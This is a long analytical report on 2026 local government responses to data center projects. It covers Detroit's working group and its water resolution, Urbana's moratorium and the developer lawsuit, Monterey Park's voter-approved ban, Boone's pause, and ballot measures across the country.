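Erma Leaphart, a conservation organizer with the Sierra Club's Michigan chapter, wanted the city to take its time. "We need development in Detroit," she said, but she added that Detroit was competitive as Michigan's largest city and didn't need to measure itself against others. Todd compared the work to writing the city's earlier rules for casinos and marijuana businesses, which had also taken time and care.

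Leaphart later led the group's subcommittee on public health and the environment. She suggested that the city might limit the number and type of data centers overall instead of judging each proposal on its own. That could matter in Detroit because the likely projects are each too small to strain the grid, but several in one neighborhood might produce a lot of noise and diesel exhaust.

Benson said the group quickly agreed that hyperscale data centers did not belong in Detroit. He cited the shortage of land and power and the lack of any political support. The planning commission began drafting after the group's June 12 meeting. Benson said that the draft would define data centers and sort them into tiers, and that commission staff were reviewing other cities' ordinances for ideas.

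Some advocates thought the process favored the industry. An agenda for the April meeting, which Detroit People's Platform obtained from Benson's office, lists 33 invitees. Six were from DTE, two from the Detroit Economic Growth Corporation, two from unions that build data centers, and one was an environmental advocate. Detroit People's Platform later withdrew from the health and environment subcommittee. Bloom said its members could not easily reach a consensus and had too little time to develop recommendations.

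Michelle Martinez, who directs an environmental justice center at the University of Michigan, also took part in the subcommittee. It first met in June, two months after the main group, and Martinez said it felt like joining "after the ink had dried." Benson rejected the complaints. He called the process "transparent and welcoming," noted that about 40 people had attended the first meeting, and told residents to go to the planning commission because the commission was writing the policy.

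The invitation list supports the complaint about balance, because the utility alone had six times as many invitees as environmental groups. But the working group only gave advice. Benson said the ordinance would go through public hearings and a community engagement process, which would give residents another chance to change it. The Eastside Community Network started a separate study group for residents only and hoped to report by early fall on what would suit their neighborhood.

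### The July resolution on water

On July 21 the council approved a second resolution, this one from Council Member Mary Waters. *Resolution Opposing the Usage of Water Resources for Data Centers*, drafted by Whitaker (2026), is narrower than its title suggests. The council opposes only the "unmitigated" use of Detroit's water to cool AI data centers, meaning use without proper monitoring or reasonable efforts to limit consumption and environmental damage. A project that recirculated its cooling water and reported its use could meet that standard.

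According to the text, a large data center can use up to 5 million gallons of water a day, though shortages are unlikely in a region with so much water. Gary Brown, who directs the city's water department, had told the working group in April that "capacity isn't an issue" because the system can serve 2 million people and could keep supplying the whole city with one treatment plant shut down.

The resolution's case therefore rests more on what happens to the water after data centers use it. A cluster of data centers could overload treatment facilities. Warm discharge can lower the oxygen in rivers and encourage algae, and water from cooling towers may carry metals, corrosion inhibitors and the long-lasting chemicals known as PFAS. The resolution lists remedies including reclaimed wastewater, closed-loop cooling and real-time monitoring.

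Like the March resolution, this one is not binding. Its only instruction is for the city clerk to send the mayor a copy. However, the planning commission could turn the resolution's standards into permit conditions. Benson also used the occasion to press for an ordinance. He said Detroit had "no protection" against a well-financed developer (BridgeDetroit, 2026).

### A disputed report on the benefits

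The day after the water vote, the Legislative Policy Division produced a report estimating that a 1-gigawatt data center could generate $107 million in city property tax over 20 years, or a little over $5 million a year. The estimate has limited relevance for Detroit because Google had already found that a project of that size would not fit at Packard and Todd had said that the city could not accommodate one anywhere.

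On July 30 Andrew Bashi, an attorney at the Great Lakes Environmental Law Center, sent the council a letter accusing its staff of plagiarism and of relying on industry-friendly sources. The first three paragraphs of the staff report's conclusion are identical to text by the Citizens Research Council, a Michigan policy research group. They have no quotation marks, only a footnote at the end of the third. The sections on jobs and community benefits also copy parts of the same work.

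Two of the other sources had industry or business backing. The utility Consumers Energy commissioned one. Public Sector Consultants wrote the other, *Economic Impacts and Policy Considerations for Data Center Development in Michigan* (2026), for the Michigan Chamber Foundation in partnership with the Detroit Regional Chamber. In March, the Michigan Chamber helped launch a group that promotes data centers, and the Detroit Regional Chamber is a member.

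Whitaker replied that his staff had cited the sources in footnotes, but he agreed that certain passages should have been in quotation marks. He said the division lacked the expertise for the detailed analysis that the law center wanted. The report also cites the "AI internet" three times, with a warning that it is subject to omissions and errors. Whitaker defended this as a way to get a summary of various sources.

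The selective copying is a more serious problem than the missing quotation marks. Eric Lupher, the president of the Citizens Research Council, said that his group lets others reprint its work if they cite it properly, and that for the most part the division had. But he agreed with the law center that the report kept the positive part of his group's analysis of construction jobs and left out the caveats. City council members who read only the staff report would have missed some of the reasons for doubt about jobs. Lupher's group itself considers the harms of data centers often overstated, and noise the most concerning of them.

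### The pause and the draft ordinance in late 2026

Sheffield's office still said in July that she had not decided on the moratorium. On July 15, nine environmental justice and community groups wrote to ask her to impose one, along with three elected officials: US Representative Rashida Tlaib, State Senator Stephanie Chang and Santiago-Romero, who had voted for the pause in March. The signers wanted more time to develop a protective policy. Their letter revived the argument over length, and critics of the working group now said Benson's schedule was too short.

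City planner Eric Fazzini wrote in the August 5 planning report that the administration had "effectively paused" permits for new "principal use" data centers while the commission and council considered the issue. A principal use is the main use of a property, so this pause does not cover a company's own server room and is narrower than the one the council requested. It is also less secure, because the mayor could lift it without a vote, and a developer whose project fits an existing zoning category could question the city's legal authority to withhold a permit.

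The draft ordinance was running late by then. In early July Todd expected draft language by the end of the month. On August 26 Benson said the commission would release it in the coming weeks, and he still aimed to have regulations in place by the end of the year. No published account from October through early December mentions a released draft, a public hearing on one or a council vote, so it is unclear how far the commission had got. With less than four weeks left and public hearings still to be held, the December 31 target looked hard to meet unless much of that work had gone unreported.

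## Urbana, Ohio: a 12-month pause and a developer's lawsuit

On March 3, 2026, the council of Urbana, a small city in western Ohio, voted to pause data centers for 12 months. Thor Equities, a New York real estate firm, had already bought farmland in the city and filed a site plan for a $1 billion data center called the Urbana Technology Hub. In June the council repealed the zoning that allowed the project, and three days later Thor sued the city in federal court.

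### A zoning change that drew no comment

The project began as a plan for an industrial park. In late 2024 a company tied to the developer Highland Real Estate agreed to buy about 94 acres of county-owned farmland on Urbana's south side for $35,000 an acre, the Springfield News-Sun reported. That December the council voted 5 to 0 for a pre-annexation agreement with the same company, an early step in bringing the land into the city.

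City officials already knew that a data center was possible. City of Urbana (2026), a timeline published in February to answer complaints about secrecy, states that the idea had come up in early conversations about the industrial park and that the zoning code had no definition covering data centers. On April 22, 2025, the council passed two ordinances, each by 7 to 0. One defined the new use, and the other made it a permitted use in the M-1 manufacturing district. Nobody from the public had spoken at the hearing a week earlier.

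The definition, as the city quotes it, covers "Computing Infrastructure Providers, Data Processing, Web Hosting, and Related Services" and does not contain the words "data center." The council took it up in the same meetings as definitions for car washes, dog washes and transportation terminals, and a resident who skimmed the agenda could easily have missed it. According to the city, no council member asked a question about it.

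Because data centers were now a permitted use, the council would not vote on a project that met the code's standards. At least one member seems to have misunderstood this. During a November 2025 debate over creating a Community Reinvestment Area, a zone in which a city can offer tax breaks, Councilman Thackery said that members could turn down a "megaproject" when someone proposed it. Law Director Mark Feinstein reminded them that they had approved data centers in April and that the tax zone did not affect whether a megaproject came. The council could refuse a tax break, but that would not stop a building the zoning already allowed. The council created the zone by a vote of 5 to 2.

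Thor was buying land by then. It paid just over $2 million for 47 acres in August and just over $3 million for another 80 or so in November, all from private owners.

### From a land purchase to a packed auditorium

Residents began to suspect a data center when a local newspaper reported the August purchase, according to *Thor Equities Plans 460,000 Sq ft Data Center Near Urbana* (Oladimeji, 2026). The council heard the details on February 17, 2026. Thor wanted a single-story building about 40 feet tall that would cover 460,000 square feet, or more than ten acres.

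About 50 residents came to that meeting, and many complained about a lack of transparency, according to Peak of Ohio's *Data center talk stirs controversy at Urbana City Council meeting*. Mayor Bill Bean said the council had held its votes in public and that nobody had guaranteed any particular development when the city annexed the land. The city also said it had signed no nondisclosure agreements. The minutes support Bean's account of the procedure, but residents could not have learned much from the April 2025 agenda. Even the school district, which has an elementary and junior high school across the street from the site, first heard about the project from local media.

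That evening the council voted 5 to 2 to take a proposed moratorium off its agenda. Opposition grew quickly over the next two weeks, and Feinstein used his authority as law director to put the measure back. In a blog post, *Cedar Bog update*, the naturalist McCormac (2026) estimated the crowd at the March meeting at 400 and mentioned two petitions with several thousand signatures each. One petition, *No Data Centers in Champaign County, Ohio!*, was open to anyone who loved the area, so the totals don't show how many Urbana voters opposed the project.

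Before the vote, council members asked Thor's representatives why they had not appeared sooner. The company said it began evaluating the land for a data center or other industrial use in mid-2025 and became confident only at the end of the year. Raj Vohra, who runs Thor's digital investments, hoped the council would see no need for a moratorium because the company had followed the existing process and zoning.

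This time the council passed the moratorium, 6 to 1. It halted new data centers larger than 10,000 square feet, exempted existing ones and took effect once the mayor signed it, according to Peak of Ohio's *Urbana City Council approves moratorium to suspend progress on data center project*. The council could end it early or extend it. During the pause, the city was to study how data centers affect water, electricity, noise, the environment and property values.

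### Cedar Bog and the neighbors

Cedar Bog is a nature preserve one and a half to two miles southwest of the site. Despite its name, it is a fen, a wetland fed mainly by groundwater rather than rain. It contains 40 percent of Ohio's rare and endangered plant species, according to WVXU's *Urbana passes moratorium on new data centers, leaving $1B proposal in limbo*. Those plants depend on groundwater that stays between 50 and 55 degrees Fahrenheit all year.

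Thor's site lies over the recharge area, where rain soaks into the aquifer that feeds the fen. Judy Page, president of the Cedar Bog Association, feared that a data center could change the amount, temperature or acidity of the groundwater, or contaminate it through runoff. "Once it's gone, it's gone," she said. The preserve's manager, Madison Sheppard, said in WYSO's *Urbana begins walking back zoning changes that permitted data centers* (2026) that even a change in water temperature would drastically alter the fen's hydrology.

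The danger depends partly on the cooling system. If the data center used as little water as its developers promised, pumping would pose a small threat. Runoff would remain a concern with any cooling system, because a large roof and paved roads over a recharge area change where rain goes. Page acknowledged many unknowns and said the association would commission studies during the pause.

People nearby had other worries. Sharlon Conrad directs Vancrest, an assisted living home down the street with 126 residents, some medically fragile. She wanted the city to make sure the site was safe for them. Connie Flanly, from a neighboring condominium development, expected noise, air pollution and higher utility bills. She said her neighbors felt overlooked and "betrayed."

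Some residents tried to stop the county from selling its 94 acres. At a meeting on February 19, County Commissioner Tim Cassady told them he would like to end the purchase agreement too. But he said the contract was legally binding and as hard for the county to get out of as for the buyer.

### What Thor promised and what it had signed

Thor's main promise was local tax revenue, which it projected at more than $5.8 million a year. The city would receive over $3 million, equal to about a third of its 2026 budget, and the schools would receive $2.8 million. Thor also expected more than 1,000 construction jobs over several years and between 30 and 80 permanent jobs.

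These figures come from the company's own analysis, which used the expected investment, projected property values and current tax rates, according to Peak of Ohio's *Thor Equities highlights economic impact of proposed Urbana data center*. Those inputs do not include a tax break, although Thor was counting on an agreement under the new tax zone, which could lower the revenue depending on its terms. The schools could not confirm their share. When Superintendent Charles Thiel asked the city about the $2.8 million, officials told him they would notify the district if negotiations began.

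Thor also said it would use closed-loop cooling and pay for the grid upgrades the project needed. Chris O'Grady of CyrusOne, a Texas data center developer that had joined the project weeks earlier, told the council that the building would use about as much water a day as 12 homes and that customers of AES Ohio, the local electric utility, would not see higher bills. The claim about bills was a prediction, since neither company sets AES Ohio's rates. Reports of the two meetings do not name a technology company that would use the building, and such a tenant might have its own power and cooling requirements.

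None of these promises was binding. In late February the only contract between the developer and the city was the pre-annexation agreement. Thor had offered to accept noise limits, but as part of a tax agreement that did not yet exist, so the city would have had to grant a tax break to get enforceable limits that way. It could instead have written noise limits into the zoning code in 2025, before it made data centers a permitted use.

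The city, on the other hand, was bound by its own zoning until the council changed it.

### An application the city would not process

Thor's engineers submitted a site plan on February 13, four days before the council was due to consider the moratorium for the first time. According to city officials, an engineer told them the same day that the application was not ready and that the applicant's lawyers had asked for it to go in anyway. Staff decided the application was incomplete and that they could not process it. They also thought the project might need approval as a major subdivision, which is a different procedure.

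Thor and its partners appealed on March 20. The city's Board of Zoning Appeals heard the case in April and sided unanimously with the staff, as Peak of Ohio's *Urbana BZA denies appeal on proposed data center site plan* (2026) reported. The staff had rejected the plan in February, though some accounts attribute that decision to the board. The board considered only whether the application was complete, not whether a data center belonged on the site.

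The hearing also led to one of Thor's later complaints. Its lawyer asked for a postponement until May 11, arguing that his clients had not received proper notice and that the board was short of members. The city replied that it had mailed notices to property owners and published them in newspapers, and several neighbors confirmed that they had received theirs. The board denied the request. In May, Thor took the dispute to the Champaign County Court of Common Pleas.

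Meanwhile the council was moving to repeal the 2025 zoning change. The city had set up a committee to study data centers, with seats for residents, the schools, the county and Cedar Bog. On May 4, before the committee had had much time to work, the council voted 4 to 2 to start the repeal at the urging of Councilwoman Amy Jumper, who had introduced the motion for the pre-annexation agreement in 2024. The planning commission backed the repeal 7 to 0, and on June 16 the council passed it unanimously, to applause and hugs in the audience.

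Thor kept buying land. On June 5 it paid about $3.4 million for nearly 100 more acres, bringing its total to about 230, according to Peak of Ohio's *Urbana City Council reverses data center zoning change*. The reported seller was Organ Farms. It is unclear whether the deal included the county's 94 acres, which were under contract at a similar price.

### What Thor argues in court

Thor sued the city, the council and the Board of Zoning Appeals on June 19 in federal court in the Southern District of Ohio. Its first argument is that the city invited the project. The city annexed the land, rezoned it for manufacturing, made data centers a permitted use and created the tax zone. Thor argues in the complaint that these "successive and deliberate actions" "paved the way" for a data center. WYSO's *Urbana backed down from rules paving way for big data centers* (2026), which drew on the filing, also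 lists a tax agreement with Thor among the city's actions. The city's minutes contradict the report of an agreement, since Feinstein told the council before it voted that it was creating the tax zone and that no agreement was under consideration.

The city may have helped Thor by writing in its own timeline that the developer had bought its land "in reliance on" the April 2025 ordinances. Officials were trying to show that the council had acted openly, but Thor says it can prove it relied on the ordinances.

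Thor says it has spent more than $19.6 million. The three reported land purchases total about $8.4 million, so more than half must have gone to something else, such as engineering or legal work. If Thor's figure includes the June purchase, that part is weaker evidence of reliance, because Thor bought the land three months into the moratorium, while the council was preparing to repeal the zoning.

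Thor's second argument is that it has a vested right to a decision under the zoning in force when it applied. K-Nova, a developer in a dispute with an Ohio village, makes the same argument, Scioto Post reported, citing the state supreme court for the rule that rights vest on the day a formal application begins. Under that rule, Thor's rights would date from February 13, before both the moratorium and the repeal, which may explain why its lawyers were in a hurry. The city can answer that it never accepted the application and that Thor's own engineer called it unready. The claim could therefore depend on whether an incomplete application counts.

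The council passed the moratorium as a resolution, which could also matter. If a resolution could not suspend Urbana's zoning code, data centers remained a permitted use until June 16. Thor would then have had four months under the old rules, enough time to complete its application if the city had been willing to take it.

Thor also alleges that city staff improperly denied the application and that the appeal that followed violated the city charter, the zoning code and Ohio law, according to Peak of Ohio's *Thor Equities files federal lawsuit against Urbana over data center project* (2026). It claims violations of its constitutional rights and says the council imposed the moratorium only after public opposition emerged. The order of events supports that last point, since the council shelved the measure in February and passed it two weeks later before a far larger crowd. But elected officials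 often change their minds when voters object, and the council had given reasons for a study.

Thor mainly wants the city to consider its proposal. That would help the company greatly if the 2025 zoning applied, because the planning commission would then review the plan under rules that allowed data centers. The company also blames the city for lost investment, delays and damaged business relationships. In a statement, it called online claims about water, noise and health "misinformation and outright nonsense" and said it still hoped to be a partner for Urbana.

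The city declined to comment on the suit, and WYSO reported that the city had 21 days to respond. By mid-July its law director had resigned. *Thor Equities*, from the industry directory Baxtel, includes a history of the site through November 2026. The history lists no ruling and does not describe the city's answer.

### A ban by popular vote

While the suit was pending, residents sought a permanent ban. On July 7, Nicole Nawman, who lives half a mile from the site, began a petition to add the ban to the city charter. The petition needed signatures equal to 10 percent of the votes in the last city election, and she submitted them a week later. A charter amendment is harder to undo than the June repeal because only another public vote can reverse it. Nawman said in WYSO's *Two Urbana residents start petitions in response to data center dispute* (2026) that she did not know how the amendment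 would affect Thor's project.

Another resident, James Cropper, started a petition the same day to recall Mayor Bean. He blamed Bean for the lawsuits and for the city's dealings with Thor, but admitted that residents had grown "complacent" and stopped attending council meetings. By mid-July he had just over half the signatures he needed.

Urbana's voters approved the ban on November 3, Martinez-Smiley (2026) reported in *Across Southwest Ohio, voters pushed back against data centers*. It applies to data centers larger than 7.5 megawatts, according to Baxtel. That is well below the 25-megawatt limit the campaign Conserve Ohio wants to add to the state constitution. The ban would almost certainly cover Thor's project, since a data center the company has proposed in Georgia, also for $1 billion, would draw 150 megawatts. All 18 Ohio communities that voted that day on whether to restrict data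 centers chose to do so, according to The Highland County Press' *Data centers go 0-for-21 in ballot initiatives around Ohio*.

The vote does not settle the lawsuit, because a court could still let Thor build under the old rules if it finds that the company has a vested right. Baxtel also reports that Thor offered a $50 million settlement after it sued, with a cap of 2 million square feet on the campus. The cap is more than four times the size of the building Thor presented to the council in February, which Baxtel describes as the first phase. The promise to use no more water than 12 homes applied only to that building. Baxtel now classifies the project as "in doubt."

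## Monterey Park, California: from a temporary pause to a permanent ban by ballot

Monterey Park, a city of about 60,000 people east of downtown Los Angeles, banned data centers by popular vote five months before Urbana did. Its council had imposed a moratorium in January 2026 because of one project in a business park. On March 4 the council voted to put a permanent ban on the June ballot. The developer withdrew before the election, and on June 2 voters approved the ban, Measure NDC, by 88 percent to 12.

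### The project on Saturn Street

The developer planned to demolish an office building at 1977 Saturn Street (Saturn Avenue in some reports) and build a one-story data center on the 16-acre site. The City of Monterey Park's *Public Review Draft Initial Study/Mitigated Negative Declaration* (2024), an environmental review, describes 218,400 square feet of floor space, a substation and 14 diesel backup generators. Private clients would have kept their servers there. The building would have drawn up to 49.9 megawatts, about half the Great Plains Institute's minimum for a hyperscale site. By February 2026 the plan had grown to 247,000 square feet and 24 generators, according to Streetsblog LA's *Monterey Park to draft ballot measure banning data centers* (2026).

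The project appealed to the city mainly for its tax revenue, which project documents estimated at about $5 million a year, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*. The city also wanted to revive the business park, Saturn Park, which had lost tenants since remote work became common, according to People's Tribune. But the nearest home was less than 500 feet from the site, and residents expected noise, air pollution and higher electricity rates.

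They also objected to the type of environmental review. California lets a city approve a project with a "mitigated negative declaration" if changes to the plan would avoid any significant harm. The alternative is a full environmental impact report, which takes longer and is more thorough. City planners had proposed the declaration. Je-Show Yang, an opponent, called it "a procedural shortcut" in a guest opinion for a local news site.

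In January the developer offered to do the full report and promised a public park and "no pass-through costs" to residents. The offer did not persuade opponents. Their Action Network petition, *No Data Centers in Monterey Park*, asked for public oversight of the report because they did not trust the company to run it.

### Would it have tripled the city's electricity use?

Steven Kung, a co-founder of No Data Center Monterey Park, said the data center would have tripled the city's electricity use, according to Hayes (2026) in *Monterey Park voters approve Measure NDC*. A Los Angeles Times article, which Governing republished as *Voters Deliver a First-of-Its-Kind Rejection of Data Centers*, said the building would have used three times as much electricity as the entire city, which would have quadrupled the total rather than tripled it.

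The city's environmental review estimates that the data center would use at most 438 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year, if it ran at full power all year. It puts annual use in Los Angeles County, which has about 10 million people, at 68,485 gigawatt-hours. If Monterey Park's residents and businesses used the county average per person, they would use about 410 gigawatt-hours a year. At full power, the data center would have roughly doubled the city's total.

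But the county average includes refineries, ports and factories, so a mostly residential city probably uses less per person. Kung's claim would be right if Monterey Park used about half the county average per person, which is possible. The Los Angeles Times figure would require about a third, which is harder to believe. That figure also conflicts with Yang's estimate that the data center would use 1.7 times as much as all the city's homes. The multiple would be even lower if businesses were included.

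Kung's claim is therefore plausible, if perhaps a little high. But it is weak evidence about electricity bills, because Southern California Edison, the local utility, serves an area far larger than the city. The project would have added 0.64 percent to the county's electricity use, and Edison told the city that it had enough supply.

### Who owned it

News reports variously name HMC StratCap, HMC Capital and DigiCo as the company behind the project. All three belong to one Australian-led group.

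The city's documents list the applicant as SDCF Monterey Park LLC. *Air Quality Analysis Memorandum* (Wyss, 2024), a consultant's memo, is addressed to the company's chief executive, Bryan Marsh. According to People's Tribune, Marsh also headed data center real estate at StratCap, an investment manager that HMC Capital owns. HMC Capital later set up DigiCo, a real estate investment trust listed on the Australian stock exchange, to hold its data centers. HMC Capital's chief executive called DigiCo "our newly established" trust in an announcement from the warehouse company Prologis.

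By 2026 DigiCo Infrastructure REIT owned the project. Its notice to the stock exchange, *DigiCo Withdraws LAX1 Development Application* (2026), lists the Saturn Street site and a neighboring one among the company's assets. The two sites covered 33 acres and had a combined book value of US$71 million.

### From the pause to the ballot

The council was due to vote on the project on December 3, 2025, but postponed the decision. Opponents held a teach-in on January 10. On January 21 the council unanimously adopted a moratorium on data center development in Saturn Park, according to Monterey Park City Council's *City Council Meeting, Jan 21, 2026* (2026), an automated summary.

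In February the council told staff to report by March 4 on whether the city could stop new data centers without being sued. Bisnow's *Monterey Park Votes To Explore A Permanent Data Center Ban* reported that the options included new zoning and a ballot measure, and quoted one critic who thought the council was giving in to "mob rule." The council clearly feared a lawsuit, but the developer does not appear to have threatened one publicly.

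The developer would have had a weaker case than Thor Equities has in Urbana. The Monterey Park application needed discretionary approval, which the council had never given, so the developer would have struggled to claim a vested right.

On March 4 all five council members voted to call a special election and put the ban on the ballot. State law allowed them to do this without a petition. The meeting ran past midnight, and the deadline for the June ballot was two days later.

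The developer withdrew the proposal about a month later. The Los Angeles Times dates the withdrawal to March, but the first local report, Colorado Boulevard's *Data Center Developer Withdraws Monterey Park Proposal* (2026), came out on April 4, and DigiCo notified the stock exchange on April 7. DigiCo's notice attributes the decision to advice from the city council that planning approval was "uncertain." The company also said it would stay out of the ballot campaign, and the measure had no formal opposition.

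On May 6 the council approved its own ordinance prohibiting data centers (Monterey Park City Council, *City Council Meeting, May 6, 2026*, 2026). By the time residents voted in June, the project was gone and the city had a ban, so they were deciding whether a future council should be able to lift it.

Early counts showed 86 percent in favor, the figure in many news reports. The later official count was 10,321 to 1,362, or 88.3 percent.

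### Why the council asked the voters

A California city's zoning must follow its general plan, the state's term for a master plan. In November 2020, Monterey Park's voters approved the plan's land use element, the chapter on what people may build where. City Attorney Berger (2026) explained in *Response to March 5, 2026 Correspondence Regarding Citywide Data Center Prohibition* that only voters can amend that chapter.

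The council banned data centers in the municipal code in May without an election, but a later council could have repealed that ordinance by an ordinary vote. Measure NDC put the ban in the land use element, where only voters can remove it. Amy Wong, a co-founder of San Gabriel Valley Progressive Action, which campaigned for the measure, said this would protect the ban even if developers spent money to elect friendlier council members.

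Voters would also have to fix any mistakes in the wording. The City of Monterey Park's *A Resolution Calling a Special Election on June 2, 2026* (2026) defines a data center as a building, group of structures or "dedicated space within a building" that houses a "large group" of networked computers for remote storage, processing or distribution of large amounts of data. The definition sets no minimum size or power use and has no exemptions. A college or hospital with a big server room might have to argue that its computers are not a "large group." The council can write zoning rules to carry out the ban, and those rules could settle some of these cases.

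The council had little time to revise the text. On March 5 Douglas Carstens, an environmental lawyer, wrote to suggest changes. Berger replied on March 6 that the council could not reconsider because the deadline was that day. The final version still has a clause about "imposition of the tax," apparently left over from another measure.

### What the ban cost, and where developers can go instead

Khara Boender of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, said the vote deprived residents of jobs, investment and tax revenue and signaled that the area was "closed for business". The tax argument is stronger than the jobs argument, because the data center would have had only about 50 permanent workers, by the Virginia auditors' figure for a building of this size, but the city gave up a projected $5 million a year. Another use of the land could replace some of that revenue.

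In June the owner, DigiCo, agreed to sell both sites for roughly what it had paid two years earlier, US$39 million for one and US$33.5 million for the other, according to Pallisco in *DigiCo sells LA data centre sites*.

Nearby Montebello, El Monte and Baldwin Park adopted temporary moratoriums, and Alhambra banned data centers in an update of its zoning code. But the City of Industry, Vernon, Commerce and Santa Fe Springs moved to attract data centers with faster permits and tax incentives. Industry and Vernon each have only about 300 permanent residents, so few people there can vote against a project. Sixteen other cities and unincorporated communities surround Industry, and Wong said their residents would bear the pollution and higher utility costs. Capital & Main's *San Gabriel Valley residents fighting data centers hit a 12-mile-long snag* (2026) describes Industry as the campaign's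 main obstacle by October.

Opposition also spread elsewhere in California. *California cities pull the plug on data centers* (Ortiz, 2026), a CalMatters story, reported at least 26 local resolutions, moratoriums or bans since June. The count comes from Food & Water Watch, which campaigns for a national halt, and includes measures that officials had only proposed. In the first half of October, Oakland's council unanimously approved a 45-day moratorium and San Francisco approved a similar one. Los Angeles County postponed a vote on a permanent hyperscale ban for unincorporated land after receiving an overwhelming number of public comments. Santa Clara considered a moratorium but went ahead with stricter rules on water and air pollution instead.

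In August, Coachella's council permanently banned large data centers. KVCR News' *Coachella becomes second California city to ban data centers* (2026) reported that the council was also considering whether to let residents vote on the ban, as Monterey Park had done.

### Local votes across the country in 2026

Monterey Park was the first US city to ban data centers by public vote, according to the Los Angeles Times, but Port Washington, Wisconsin, had already voted on a related question on April 7. That vote appears to have been the first US municipal referendum aimed at a data center, according to Katzenberger's (2026) *A ragtag Wisconsin group leads America’s first anti-data center referendum*. A large data center campus by the developer Vantage had divided the city of about 12,000 people. The measure requires voter approval for special tax districts with a base value or project costs above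 $10 million, but does not ban data centers, and it passed 2,710 to 1,371, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*.

The number of local measures grew quickly late in the year. As of August 11, Ballotpedia (2026), which tracks elections, had identified only eight certified for the 2026 ballot. By November 4, voters had decided 47 and favored tighter control in 46, according to *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026).

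Of those 47 votes, 41 took place on November 3, in ten states. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) counts twelve partial bans and five full ones, of which one was in Alhambra, California, and the rest were in Florida and Ohio. Three towns in Maine adopted six-month moratoriums. Nine of the 40 results against data centers came from nonbinding questions.

Some votes concerned particular sites. In Wilmington, Ohio, voters rejected four rezonings that would have allowed a proposed $6 billion data center on residential land. Boulder City, Nevada, refused to add data centers to the uses it allows in part of the Eldorado Valley. In Janesville, Wisconsin, voters required another public vote before any project costing more than $450 million, including a data center, can go ahead on a former General Motors site.

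The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement for extra review of certain developments, including data centers, though they were not voting to approve a project.

These results don't show that 98 percent of American communities oppose data centers, because most measures came from citizen petitions, which tend to succeed where opponents are already organized. In September, Ballotpedia found that 31 of 38 measures had reached the ballot this way (Montminy, 2026, *Data Centers on the Ballot*). But the wording of the questions doesn't explain the results, because voters rejected all 13 of the November measures in which a yes vote would have helped data centers. There is also some evidence of wider opposition in Ohio, which held 21 of the votes. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new construction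 (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

No state voted on data centers statewide. Supporters of a proposal to put a 25-megawatt limit in Ohio's constitution missed the July 1 deadline to collect 413,487 signatures and now aim for the November 2027 ballot. Three more local votes were due in December: two in Clarksville, Arkansas, on bonds for data centers, and one in Mandan, North Dakota, on a ban.

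## Boone, North Carolina: a pause before any developer came

Boone is a town of about 19,000 people in the Blue Ridge Mountains and home to Appalachian State University. On March 23, 2026, its council voted 5 to 0 to halt data centers and cryptocurrency mining for a year. Particular projects had prompted the pauses in Urbana and Monterey Park, but *North Carolina Moratoria* (2026), an inventory of local measures, lists no known project behind Boone's.

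### From a request to a vote in 26 days

Mayor Dalton George raised the subject at a council meeting on February 25. He wanted to be proactive and cited Canton, a mountain town west of Asheville, according to the minutes in the March hearing packet, the Town of Boone's *Town Council Special Meeting* (2026). WFAE's *Canton passes a 12-month moratorium on data centers and cryptocurrency mining* (2026) reported that Canton's board had unanimously approved the pause two weeks earlier. Canton had a more immediate reason to act, because people had asked about putting a data center or a cryptocurrency mine on the site of its former paper mill.

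At least 93 data centers operate in North Carolina, and companies have announced more than 20 new projects since the start of 2025, according to Thomae's *Data center moratorium fever for NC local governments* (2026). Data center plans in Stokes and Forsyth counties had drawn opposition, and residents and environmental groups sued over the Stokes plan in March, according to WUNC's *Boone to weigh temporary ban on data centers*.

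The environmental group MountainTrue supplied many of the arguments in Boone. Its representative Andy Hill told the council that data centers use tremendous amounts of electricity and water and offer no direct benefit to the community. He also warned that they can discharge "superheated water," which could harm streams, fishing, tourism and local breweries. That term is an exaggeration if taken literally, because cooling water is below its boiling point when it leaves a data center. It is still warm, however, and can harm a cold mountain stream. Alex Edgerton, a resident, worried about water supplies and infrastructure in a region still recovering from Hurricane Helene. Council Member Eric Plaag asked how data centers dispose of chemical coolants at the end of their life.

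The Boone Town Council voted unanimously to have staff prepare a one-year moratorium. Nearly 100 residents came to the March hearing to support it, according to WataugaOnline's *Boone Town Council Passes One-Year Data Center Moratorium 5-0* (2026). George said the town was "just trying to get ahead of it," as WFAE's *Boone approves data center development moratorium* reported.

### A manufacturing category that did not fit

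Boone's zoning code does not define data centers. Town Attorney Allison Meade told the council that the town currently allows them as manufacturing in its M-1 district. They fall under Use 14.10, "Manufacturing, Other," a catch-all meant for plants that assemble, finish or package goods. The standards for that use cover visible emissions, odors, electrical disturbance, noise and dust.

The staff report concludes that this category does not adequately anticipate data centers. It lists concerns including high demand for power and water, hazardous materials, discarded electronics and liquid coolants. Staff also questioned whether data centers suit Boone's topography. They drew on Nichols's guide for the American Planning Association and cited the town's climate plan, which aims to cut energy use in buildings.

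The ordinance slightly overstates the gap in the town's rules. It lists "significant noise" among the town's concerns and says existing rules do not address them, but the staff report says Use 14.10 covers noise. That standard was meant for factories and might not work well for fans that run all night.

Boone's terrain makes a hyperscale campus unlikely, but a much smaller data center could still be a burden. George told The Appalachian, the university's student newspaper, that the town's utility is small and a data center would strain it badly. County staff estimate that a small data center uses 1 to 10 megawatts, enough to power 700 to 7,000 homes, according to WataugaOnline's *Watauga County Commissioners Meet Tuesday* (2026). A town of Boone's population would have roughly 7,000 homes, so a 10-megawatt data center could use about as much electricity as all of them.

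So it makes sense that the pause sets no minimum project size. But the ordinance doesn't define any of the uses it halts, and it covers any "similar use," so a company planning a small server building would have to ask the town whether the pause applied.

Boone may not be able to turn the pause into a permanent ban. Meade warned that a recent state law prevents the town from removing data centers from the uses allowed in the M-1 district, because that would be "down-zoning," a change that reduces what owners may do with their land. George has said the council will pursue both regulations and prohibitions, but by Meade's account it can only use regulations, such as limits on noise or water use. If no data center could meet those limits, a developer could argue that the town had down-zoned the land anyway.

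### Why the pause covers cryptocurrency mining

Cryptocurrency mines run large numbers of computers around the clock to earn digital money such as bitcoin. The computers use a lot of power, and their cooling fans can be loud. Western North Carolina had disputes over these mines several years before its councils had to deal with the AI boom. A research file that the Town of Waynesville compiled for its planning board includes a 2023 CNN report about the "blare" of a mine in a Blue Ridge town and a petition from Cherokee County, at the state's western tip.

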